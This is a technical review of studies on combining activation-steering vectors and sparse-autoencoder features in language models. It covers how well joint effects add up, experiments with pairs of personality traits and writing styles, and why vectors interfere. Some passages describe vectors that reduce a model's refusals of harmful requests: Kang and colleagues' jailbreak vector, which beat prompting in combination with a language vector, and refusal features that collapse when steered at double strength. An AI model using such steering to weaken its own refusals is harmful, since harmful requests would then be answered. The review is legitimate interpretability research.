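The steering experiment used directions from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025). At each layer, *CorrSteer* selected the SAE feature whose activation correlated best with correct answers, and set its steering strength to its average activation when the model answered correctly. Ma and colleagues took 16 of these directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer between 12 and 30. They added 1,024 different subsets of the directions to the model and measured its overall accuracy with each subset on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. They used half the subsets for fitting and half for testing.

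Single-feature effects predicted accuracy poorly, with a residual (SAR₁) of 0.6424 and a rank fidelity of 0.5874. Adding pairwise effects reduced the residual to 0.3891 and raised rank fidelity to 0.7790, but these predictions were still far worse than those from single-feature effects alone when features were removed.

The results also varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Residual, single effects | Residual, with pairs | Rank fidelity, single effects | Rank fidelity, with pairs |
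|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.224 | 0.187 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
| Chemistry | 0.918 | 0.565 | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| Physics | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Law | 0.769 | 0.928 | 0.506 | 0.416 |

Adding pairwise terms greatly improved the predictions for chemistry but worsened those for law, and the residual was higher with them in five of the 14 subjects. A formula that fits the old combinations better can predict new ones worse if it has partly fitted noise. Each subject had only 100 questions, so one changed answer moved its accuracy by a percentage point.

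Applying more directions together made their joint effect harder to predict. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 384 subsets, SAR₁ was 0.26 for six directions, 0.50 for eight and 0.79 for 20. For 16 directions it was 0.78, compared with 0.64 in the full experiment, so limited data probably accounts for some of the residual. The residual grew much less when Ma and colleagues removed features from Gemma-3 1B. On indirect object identification, it rose from 0.055 with six features removed to 0.069 with 20.

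### Why the two tests differ

The gap between a residual of a few percent and one of 64% is large, but the tests differ in more than whether they remove or add. The removal experiments changed one layer, measured logits, and used a separate formula for each prompt. The steering experiment changed up to 16 layers, measured accuracy, and used one formula for the average over all 1,400 questions.

Measuring effects by accuracy can create interactions even when the effects on the logits are additive, just as measuring them by probability can. If the correct answer's logit is 1 below that of the model's top answer, and each of two directions narrows the gap by 0.6, the model answers correctly only when both are applied.

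There was also little variation in accuracy to predict. Cho and colleagues found that adding the best feature at every layer raised Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 32.13% to 34.71%. When added alone, 5 of the 31 features improved accuracy on validation questions. If most combinations differ by a point or two, a few questions that the model narrowly gets right or wrong can account for much of the variance.

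The effects of removing features may be more additive than the effects of adding directions. Removing some of a prompt's own features keeps the activation within a range bounded by what the model computed for that prompt. Adding directions can push the activation into regions that the model rarely encounters, where the later layers may respond less predictably. This explanation is an interpretation, since no experiment here isolates it.

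In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the slope of a model's response to predict the effect of steering with one SAE feature. The predictions were very accurate for small steps. When the step matched the feature's highest observed activation, nearly all of them still had the right sign. At five times that step size, most were off by more than half the size of the predicted effect.

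In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. As steering strength increased, the log-odds of the target concept first changed linearly, then flattened. The models also became less coherent, which the researchers explain by assuming that normal activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and that strong steering pushes them off it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests this idea more directly with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line took the model's outputs far from their natural pattern, while steering along a curve fitted to real activations kept them close to it.

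An objection is that the strengths in the MMLU-Pro experiment weren't extreme, because each matched a feature's normal activation. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a single direction at such a strength should behave fairly predictably. If leaving the normal range is the explanation, the directions must cause this in combination. That is plausible. When Cho and colleagues added a set of refusal-related features to Gemma-2 2B at their normal strengths, refusals of harmful requests rose from 46% to 60%, but at twice those strengths the model collapsed and the rate fell to 7.5%.

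Removal isn't always additive either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines attention heads from the circuit for identifying indirect objects. Some are backups that take over when the primary heads are missing. Removing all 11 primary and backup heads changed the model's preference for the correct answer by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 predicted by adding their separate effects. Removing only the three primary heads changed it by 0.28, close to the sum of their separate effects. The effects of removing a random group of 11 heads were also roughly additive. Removing one component at a time can therefore miss a large joint effect when components are redundant. Ma and colleagues' 16 most active features may contain few such backups.

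### From one prompt to another

The good predictions for removal also apply only within a prompt, since each prompt had its own coefficients. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Of the 10,632 features that were linked to facts about cities and had enough data, only 25 moved the logits in a consistent direction. Features involved in copying or following rules from the prompt were similarly inconsistent, perhaps because copying "apple" requires raising a different logit from copying "car".

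A feature's measured effect on one prompt therefore only weakly predicts its effect on the next, even when nothing else is added. This problem arises at every token with a steering vector, because it adds the same direction regardless of context.

Ma and colleagues also measured only next-token preferences and multiple-choice answers, but traits such as warmth or sycophancy develop over a whole reply. Small interactions at one token could accumulate or fade over hundreds of tokens, and neither experiment can show which.

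## What happens when several trait vectors are added together?

In 2023, Alex Turner ran one of the first experiments to combine steering vectors, using a small network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through a maze. During training, the network was rewarded for reaching cheese, which was always near the top-right corner. Turner made a cheese vector by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. To make a top-right vector, he compared a maze where the mouse could get further into the corner with one where it couldn't.

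Subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, and adding the top-right vector often drew it to the corner. Doing both produced both changes, and Turner described the effects as "roughly additive". He based this on diagrams of the mouse's preferred moves and didn't calculate an interaction. Even a single vector's effect didn't always scale with its multiplier. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and adding too large a multiple of the top-right vector made the mouse's moves nonsensical.

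Early results in language models were less encouraging. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, myopia (preferring rewards sooner), wealth-seeking, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. They scored each behaviour by the share of two-option questions that the model answered in line with it. They then merged the five vectors into one at layer 15, trying both sums and means, with and without weighting each vector by the strength that had worked best for it alone. Most merged vectors had weaker effects than the separate ones, and some made the model give nearly the same answer to every question. Myopia was the only behaviour that still moved substantially in the intended direction, and answers on immigration tended to move the opposite way.

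Adding each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, looked more promising. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had to their own vectors alone. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. Sycophancy didn't respond, but its vector had barely worked alone either. But the comparison is biased towards separate layers, because the researchers tried 81 overall strengths for that method and only four merged vectors in each direction. Separate layers may also cause problems because, as *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out, each vector comes from unsteered activations and may fit poorly once a vector at an earlier layer has changed them.

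Multiple-choice answers give little information about how a combination of vectors affects a whole reply. Three groups tested whole replies in 2026, and their results ranged from almost perfect addition to frequent collapse.

### Pairs of personality traits

The most favourable results come from Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*. They made ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion. They chose layer 20 after comparing five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini scored each trait from 0 to 100, and on a sample of 200 replies its scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts.

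In one experiment, they added the inventive and nervous vectors, each at strength 1. They also scored carelessness, because the nervous and careless vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60 and might affect each other's traits. The table compares the observed scores with the additive prediction.

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive vector | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
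| Nervous vector | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, if the effects add | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, observed | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The interactions are −0.3, −0.6 and 0. The inventive vector adds 0.7 points to carelessness and the nervous vector adds 7.7. Added to the baseline of 2.8, these give exactly the observed 11.2. The exact match is partly luck, since scores in a similar experiment by the same group had margins of error of about a point, but the side effect was clearly predictable from the single-vector results.

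Trait scores are not always this close to additive. Steering with the nervous vector at strength 2 is the same as adding two copies of it at strength 1. One copy raises the nervous score by 32.6, so two copies would give a score of 78.2 if their effects were additive, but the actual score was 96.8. The nervous vector therefore interacts much more with a copy of itself than with the inventive vector. One likely reason the inventive and nervous vectors are closer to additive is that each has almost no effect on the other's target trait.

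In a second experiment, the effects of two vectors look additive at first but may include a large interaction. Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Across five layers, the extraversion score changed by at most 1.2 points, which they take as evidence that the two vectors work independently. The agreeableness score is more informative, and the table compares it with their separate results for the compassionate vector alone.

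| Strength of compassionate vector | Score without outgoing vector | Additive prediction with it | Observed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 98.4 |

When Feng and colleagues added the compassion vector, the results were within about a point of the prediction, but the scores were so close to 100 that most positive interactions would have been invisible. Subtracting the compassion vector lowered the score by 19 points on its own, but by only 5.7 points when they also added the outgoing vector. The outgoing vector alone changed the score by just 0.2 points, yet it seems to have cancelled more than two thirds of the effect of subtracting compassion.

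These figures come from two experiments, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap. The outgoing vector alone gives an extraversion score of 85.0 in both, which suggests that the scales match. Confirming the interaction would require testing all four conditions in one experiment.

Feng and colleagues also built a system in which the model chooses a new mix of vectors at each turn of a conversation by setting a strength for each of the five dimensions. Over 800 turns with Qwen2.5-7B, a judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one 83.4% of the time. The system drops any vector with a predicted strength below 0.5, and lowering that cutoff to 0.3 reduced the win rate by one point. Mixing vectors can evidently be useful, but we can't tell from a comparison with an unsteered model whether their effects add.

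### All 171 pairs of 19 traits

A few successful pairs could be exceptions. To find out how common success is, Zeng, Emami and Choi tested every pair of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B (*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, 2026). The traits include the Big Five personality traits as well as humour, optimism, sarcasm, anger and evil. They added both vectors at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5, the highest in their single-vector tests. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scored the replies from 0 to 100.

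The traits were first sorted by how much the model shows them without steering and how much steering adds. A trait is natural if its unsteered score is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is steerable if its unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. Three of the 19 traits were natural and the other 16 were steerable.

For each pair, they then compared each trait's joint score with its highest score under its own vector alone:

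- **Constructive:** both traits score at least 50 in the pair, and neither falls by more than 20 points.
- **Dominant:** one trait scores at least 50 in the pair, while the other falls by more than 20 points.
- **Destructive:** both traits fall by more than 20 points.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
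| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |
| All | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 | 86.2 |

Only 37% of the pairs kept both traits. All 40 destructive pairs combined two steerable traits, and they made up a third of such pairs. For example, evil combined poorly with sarcasm, anger and sycophancy, while agreeableness and conscientiousness combined well.

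Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors that prevent a collapse. That fits the results, but part of the explanation is that the model shows these traits even without steering. Two natural traits would have a combined unsteered score of at least 140, and their vectors add little, so the combination has little to disrupt. The evidence also comes from only three natural traits in one model, and all 48 mixed pairs include one of them. If the pattern holds more widely, it would be convenient, because unsteered scores alone usually identify the natural traits.

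The definitions of the three labels overlap, and they don't cover every pair. If two traits both fall from 90 to 60, the pair counts as both dominant and destructive. Feng and colleagues' inventive and nervous pair would get no label. It is almost perfectly additive, since neither trait lost even a point, but its nervous score of 44.8 is too low for the pair to count as constructive.

Destructive pairs can be additive too. Suppose humour and sombreness each score 30 without steering, and each rises to 75 with its own vector and falls to 0 with the other. If the effects add, both traits score 75 + 0 − 30 = 45 when the vectors are applied together. The pair is destructive because both scores are 30 points below their single-vector values, but the interaction is zero. The labels don't show this because they don't account for how each vector affects the other's trait.

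Constructive pairs needn't be additive, because each trait can lose up to 20 points, and they may not show both traits strongly. The 64 constructive pairs had a mean combined score of 106.1. Without the three natural pairs, the mean is about 103, barely above the definition's minimum of 100. If Zeng and colleagues applied the definition as written, most of these pairs were only just above that minimum.

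The comparison with single vectors may also exaggerate the losses. Each trait's reference score is the highest it reached when steered alone, but the joint score comes from one fixed layer and strength. If a trait did best at layer 25, some of its apparent loss would come from moving its vector to layer 20. Zeng and colleagues chose layer 20 because it was the most common best layer, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also have only one row of data per pair, so they can't estimate how many pairs near a cutoff would change label in a second run.

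### Up to four writing styles

Subbiah and colleagues tested writing styles instead of personality traits. They made 36 vectors for styles such as bullet points, rhyme, archaic language and sarcasm, and used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For pairs, they compared five settings: an orthogonalised sum, the two vectors applied at different layers, a tuned mean, and a mean of unit vectors at layer 16 or layer 20. The table shows how far trait expression fell, on average, from the single-vector score, in points out of 100, and how coherent the text was.

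| Setting | Fall in trait score, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Fall in trait score, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised sum | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of unit vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Trait expression fell substantially in every setting. The first three also produced text that scored well below 75 for coherence, the minimum Subbiah and colleagues had required of each vector alone. The means of unit vectors kept the text coherent, but at layer 16 they lost the most trait expression in both models. In Qwen, the mean of unit vectors at layer 20 lost the least and just passed the coherence threshold, so more coherent text doesn't always mean weaker traits.

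Orthogonalising made no clear difference. The loss in Qwen was 28.5 points with orthogonalising and 26.6 with different layers. In Llama, the losses were 15.7 and 18.9 points. With standard errors of roughly 2.5 to 3 points, neither difference is convincing. The experiment was also a weak test because it did not include a plain sum at a shared layer, and the two settings were identical for traits with different best layers.

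One trait often came out stronger than the other. Subbiah and colleagues say this was more noticeable with unit vectors. The average scores in Qwen are consistent with this, with the first trait averaging 63.0 and the second 49.7 at layer 20. But in Llama, the tuned mean produced the widest gap, with averages of 61.9 and 42.8. These averages can understate the imbalance within pairs, since a pair dominated by its first trait can offset one dominated by its second.

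To test more than two vectors, Subbiah and colleagues switched from short questions to email and summary writing tasks. GPT-4o rated how well each text followed the requested styles, from −2 to 2. Trait expression fell with every method as they added vectors, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below. The text stayed coherent with the means of unit vectors but became incoherent with the other methods. The best compromise between trait expression and coherence was the mean of unit vectors at layer 20 for Qwen and the tuned mean for Llama.

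Conflicting instructions are unlikely to explain the decline, because the benchmark combines styles that are meant to be compatible, such as sarcasm, hyperbole and an informal tone. The change of task is a more serious complication, because many vectors worked less well on emails, and especially on summaries, than on short questions even when used alone. The low scores with four vectors therefore reflect both poor transfer to a new task and any interaction between the vectors.

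### Weak doses and excessive steering

A trait may score lower in a combination because its vector is added at a lower strength, because the total amount of steering is too large, or because the other vector specifically interferes with it. Only this interference would make the two traits incompatible.

In Subbiah and colleagues' experiments, reduced strength could account for much of the loss with unit vectors. When they tuned a vector alone, they searched multiples from 1 to 5 times its natural length, then made small adjustments. In an averaged pair of unit vectors, each vector has roughly the typical natural length for that layer. A vector that worked best alone at a multiple of 3 would have about a third of that strength in the pair, but its reference score would still come from the full strength. The experiments lack a control that tests each vector alone at its reduced strength.

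The other settings generally have the opposite problem, because they apply most or all of each vector even though tuning may already have brought each one close to the coherence limit. One exception is when the tuned mean halves the doses.

A single strong vector can damage the text, so incoherence under two vectors is weak evidence that they conflict. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* steers a model between calm and stormy prose with one vector. A judge gave Joseph Conrad's own passages an average coherence score of 4.91, while outputs from the eight settings that the researchers kept averaged 3.5.

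Over-steering could also explain some of Zeng and colleagues' destructive pairs, since both vectors were at maximum strength. For example, combining anger and evil weakened both traits, which is odd because they hardly seem like opposites. Garbled text or a refusal would score low on both traits. The pair results don't include coherence scores, which could help separate these explanations.

The study also lacked a control using random vectors of equal length, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Van der Weij and colleagues used a similar control when they steered a model away from writing code. They shuffled the numbers within each vector, which keeps its length but changes its direction. The equivalent for pairs of traits would combine the anger vector with a shuffled evil vector.

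The length of the summed vector can't fully explain why some pairs are destructive, because 35 pairs of steerable traits kept both traits at the same nominal strengths. The destructive pairs did have somewhat more similar vectors (mean cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs), and similar vectors produce a longer sum. But for two vectors of equal length, that difference makes the sum only about 5% longer. The same nominal strength could still be excessive for one pair and harmless for another if the vectors have different natural lengths or the model is more sensitive in some directions.

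### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different pairs. Feng and colleagues chose the inventive and nervous vectors because they were nearly orthogonal, while Zeng and colleagues tested every pair, including traits that seem likely to clash, such as humour and sombreness. The one additive pair that Feng and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the 37% success rate that Zeng and colleagues found.

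Strength probably matters too. Feng and colleagues applied each vector in their pair at strength 1, while the 171-pair study used 2.5. Interactions tend to grow faster with strength than separate effects do, so some of Zeng and colleagues' pairs might add well at lower strengths, although the two groups also used different models. Kang and colleagues report that simply adding language, conciseness and jailbreak vectors works reliably when each has a suitable layer and strength. Other researchers have moved to learned combinations, which lose the convenience of steering without training.

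The measures differ too. Feng and colleagues' table contains enough scores to calculate an interaction, Zeng and colleagues sort pairs by cutoffs, and Subbiah and colleagues average the losses. Van der Weij and colleagues' multiple-choice scores don't require a language-model judge, but a vector may steer towards an answer's letter rather than its content. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reassigned the answer letters A, B and C after making the vector, and steering favoured the old letters more than the intended answers. Van der Weij and colleagues' data reduce this risk because the answers that match each behaviour are split evenly between the two options.

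Running the same pairs at several strengths, with matching controls at each strength, could test these explanations. Until someone does this, a destructive label or a 40-point loss is good evidence that a particular steering setup failed, but not that the model can't express both traits at once.

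## Why do combined vectors interfere?

Two steering vectors can interfere even when the model can express both traits at once. Their directions may overlap, or one may be much longer than the other, and either would cause interference even if every layer were linear. Each vector may also reduce the other's contribution when the model rescales its activations, a non-linear effect that occurs even when the vectors are orthogonal. Finally, the vectors may change as they pass from one layer to the next.

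### Overlapping directions

Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c. Adding both moves the activation along the first vector's direction by

v₁ · (v₁ + v₂) = 1 + c

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The push along the second vector's direction is also 1 + c.

*ORBIT* reports the cosine similarities between steering vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The concise and expert vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.45, so adding both reduces the push along each to 0.55 of what it would be alone. For the casual and empathetic vectors, the similarity is 0.46 and the push along each rises to 1.46 times. Using the same strengths for both pairs would therefore understeer the first and oversteer the second.

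An experimenter could compensate by raising the strengths of concise and expert to 1/0.55, or about 1.8 each, to restore the full push in both directions. But the combined vector would then have length 1.9, compared with 1.4 for an orthogonal pair with the same push in both directions. Opposed vectors therefore use up more of the limited steering that a model can take before its text becomes incoherent.

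The effect of overlap can be measured by applying each vector alone, so overlap by itself doesn't create an interaction. The expert vector alone moves the activation by −0.45 along the concise direction, so anyone who has measured that side effect can predict the combined shift of 0.55. Feng and colleagues' nervous vector overlaps with their careless one, and its side effect on carelessness was almost the same in a joint run as when it was applied alone. Overlap looks like a conflict mainly in experiments that ignore such side effects.

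These calculations also assume that the push along a vector's direction determines how strongly the trait appears. That may be wrong if the vectors overlap because of something incidental to the trait. For example, if the expert examples were longer than the others, part of the expert vector would encode length, and cancelling that part might not make the replies less expert.

### Unequal lengths

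A difference-in-means vector is the average of the differences between paired examples. Its length depends on how closely those differences agree in direction, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel out.

A longer vector can dominate a plain sum, and the imbalance in length varies by layer. Among *ORBIT*'s personality vectors for Llama-3.2-3B, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7. The ratio fell to 1.4 by layer 14 and rose to 1.6 by layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed between layers, so moving a sum to another layer can change which trait dominates. In larger models, Kang and colleagues instead found that vectors had similar lengths in early layers, but the language vector later grew much longer than the conciseness vector.

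If two orthogonal vectors have lengths 2.8 and 1, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer one and 0.34 with the shorter one. Adding the sum still moves the activations by 1 in the shorter vector's direction. The shorter vector's contribution becomes too small only if the experimenter then scales down the whole sum to keep the text coherent.

Unequal lengths cause more interference when the vectors also oppose each other. If two vectors had lengths 1 and 2.8 and a cosine similarity of −0.45, the longer one would push the activation by −0.45 × 2.8 = −1.26 along the shorter one's direction. The net push in that direction would be 1 − 1.26 = −0.26, so the shorter vector's trait would weaken even with its vector added. The longer vector would keep 84% of its push along its own direction.

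Scaling both vectors to length 1 removes this imbalance but leaves the overlap. *ORBIT* points out that changing one vector's strength then also changes the push along the other's direction, so the strengths depend on one another and become harder to tune with each added trait.

### Normalisation

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 apply RMSNorm to the residual stream before attention and the MLP, as *Angular Steering* (2025) notes. RMSNorm divides the activation by a measure of its overall size, then multiplies each number by a learned weight. Ignoring the weights, this preserves the activation's direction but removes information about its length. A steering vector's influence therefore depends on its length divided by the total length of the activation.

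Steering vectors can interfere even when they are at right angles to one another, because each added vector increases the activation's total length and so reduces the other vectors' share of it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vectors are at right angles to it and to one another. Adding one vector of length 20 gives a total length of √(10² + 20²) = 22.4, so the vector's share is 20/22.4 = 0.89. Adding a second vector of length 20 raises the total to 30 and cuts the first one's share to 0.67. If both vectors have length 5 instead, adding the second only cuts the first one's share from 0.45 to 0.41.

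| Length of each vector | Share of one vector alone | Share of each of two | Share of each of four | Share left for the original activation with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The squares of the shares add up to 1, so n orthogonal vectors of equal length can't each have a share above 1/√n (0.71 for two vectors, 0.5 for four), however strong the steering. Raising all the strengths together eventually does little except shrink the original activation's share.

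Unlike overlap, this is a true interaction. Used alone, the second vector has no effect on the first one's share, so additivity predicts no change. The interaction is −0.23 at length 20 and −0.04 at length 5. The second-derivative term for small vectors is zero here, so the interaction comes from higher-order terms. These grow with the cube of the strength, so doubling two weak vectors makes the interaction about eight times as large.

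How much this matters in practice depends on the strengths researchers use. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests vectors up to the length of the activation, so the middle row of the table is the top of its range, and the bottom row is extreme. In the middle row, adding the second vector reduces the first one's share by about 18%. That reduction is too small to explain a collapse by itself unless the behaviour is very sensitive to small changes in share.

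Some direct evidence suggests that normalisation can weaken a vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. The paper then tested vectors trained at each step between the MLPs of layers 24 and 25. Placing the vector just after layer 25's input normalisation closed the gap with layer 25. However, this experiment used one vector at a time, and the effect could come from the normalisation's learned weights instead of its rescaling.

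Broader evidence also supports the idea that direction matters more than length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Scaling every activation to the same length had little effect on how well simple classifiers detected these concepts. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance.

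Their steering experiments also show why two strong vectors may leave little of the activation for anything else. Some of their methods turn the activation until it has a chosen cosine similarity with the concept's direction, up to 0.7. One concept at 0.7 leaves √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71 of the activation's length for everything else. Two orthogonal concepts at 0.7 would leave only 0.14, and two at 0.75 are impossible because their squared similarities would sum to more than 1.

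Aparin and Gaintseva steered only one concept at a time, but they found signs that steering can displace other information. At a setting of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer gave more fluent text than keeping its original length, with almost no change in the concept's strength. They suggest that the extra length leaves more capacity for other information. That explanation is uncertain, because a model that normalises activations before each attention and MLP step removes the extra length before those steps can use it. In such a model, the extra length can only affect how far later additions turn the activation.

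### Changes between layers

When two vectors enter at different layers, the layers in between transform the earlier one. If F stands for everything the model computes there, the activation at the later layer is

h₂′ = F(h₁ + α₁v₁) + α₂v₂

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the layers between two injection points subtract half of the first number from the second. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), both with strength 1. If v₁ is added before these layers and v₂ after them, the layers change v₁ to (1, −0.5), and the total push is (1, 0.5). If v₂ is added before them and v₁ after, v₂ passes through unchanged, and the total push is (1, 1). Swapping the injection points therefore doubles the push on the second number. The vectors are originally orthogonal, but in the first arrangement v₁ has a cosine similarity of −0.45 with v₂ by the point where v₂ is added.

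This example is linear, so it still produces no interaction. In real models, the later vector may also fit the shifted activations poorly. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* tries to fix this by training each new vector on a mixture of unsteered and already steered activations. The goal was to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5, and perplexity measured how unnatural the text was.

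| Steering | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separately trained vectors barely changed the traits and damaged the text far more than those trained in sequence. This may be because they no longer suit the shifted activations. But they also overlapped, especially the vectors for extraversion and openness, and training in sequence greatly reduced that overlap. The improvement could therefore come from less overlap, a better fit to the shifted activations, or both.

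Researchers make a separate vector for each layer, so the overlap between two traits can change with depth. Some of *ORBIT*'s tone pairs are nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Changing layers may therefore only replace one kind of interference with another.

The order in which two vectors are added at a single layer makes no difference, but order can matter for methods that rotate the activation towards one trait and then the next. In *ORBIT*'s experiments, rotating towards empathy and then sycophancy left the empathy score at its unsteered 6.75 out of 10, while the reverse order raised it to 7.31. *ORBIT* concludes that the last trait dominates, but its other pair doesn't follow that rule, since the conciseness score rose slightly when conciseness came first and not at all when it came last.

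### Is orthogonality the reason some pairs work?

Kang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that orthogonal vectors combine better. They tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion. One vector switched the reply from English to one of nine other languages, one shortened the reply, and one reduced refusals. They added the language vector about a fifth of the way through each model and the other two just under halfway, each at the strength that had worked best alone. For comparison, they prompted the unsteered models for the same behaviour.

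Together, the language and refusal vectors beat prompting on average in all four models, most clearly in the largest. The language and conciseness vectors together generally did worse than prompting, and their results varied more between languages. All three vectors together beat prompting in every model, but again with more variation.

The cosine similarities broadly match these results. All three pairs were close to orthogonal at every depth, except that language and conciseness overlapped slightly in late layers. The language and refusal pair also showed a hint of the same pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter model, adding the refusal vector made results worse than language steering alone only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers. Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors may need to be orthogonal to combine well, but they call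 this evidence preliminary.

Two pairs are too few to establish that, especially since they differ in more than overlap. Prompted models often refused harmful requests, so the refusal vector was compared against a weak baseline. Asking a model to be brief probably works much better, so the conciseness vector was compared against a stronger one.

The conciseness score may also create some of the apparent conflict. It measures how many tokens a reply saves compared with a baseline. If a language needs 1.5 times as many tokens as English to say the same thing, a reply with half the content of an English baseline would score 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 instead of 0.5, even if the vectors didn't interfere. Kang and colleagues found more overlap for languages that need more tokens, and they suspect that the overlap partly reflects sequence length. If so, token counts could explain both the overlap and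 the lower scores.

Another problem is that the two vectors overlap in late layers but are added in the first half of the model, where they are nearly orthogonal. The late overlap could still matter if the steered activations come to resemble the late-layer vectors, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Subbiah and colleagues orthogonalised their vectors to remove the overlap, but this didn't restore the lost trait expression, which should have returned if overlap were the main cause of interference. The test was weak, but the result counts against overlap as the whole explanation.

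Orthogonalising also doesn't give both traits their full push, because only the second vector loses the shared part. These are the resulting pushes along the original directions:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Plain sum | After orthogonalising the second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | −0.45 | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.35 |
| Casual, empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46, 1.46 | 1.00, 1.25 |

For the opposed pair, conciseness recovers completely, but the expert vector has even less effect than before. Overlap could therefore still be part of the problem even when the two traits don't both recover.

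*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) is more favourable to orthogonalising. It reports that the method solves both the over- or under-steering caused by correlated vectors and the tendency of a second trait's setting to partly undo the first. But it measures how much one trait's score changes as the other's setting varies, and how wide a range of scores remains available. Two controls can become more independent without either trait reaching the level it had alone, so this result doesn't contradict that of Subbiah and colleagues.

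### Can vectors avoid overlapping?

Some overlap may be unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions. If a model represents more than d concepts as directions, some of those directions must overlap, even if the concepts are logically independent.

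The paper's example has three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. At most two of their directions can be orthogonal, so changing at least one of the concepts must also affect another. If the three directions are spaced evenly around a circle, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. Adding unit vectors in all three directions shifts each concept by 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the vectors cancel completely.

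This argument is weaker for language models, which have far more dimensions. Activations in Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02. The cosine similarity between the concise and expert vectors is −0.45, more than 20 times as large in magnitude, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to explain it. A more likely reason is that expert answers tend to be long. Crowding could still be worse than this estimate suggests if real activations vary mainly along a few directions.

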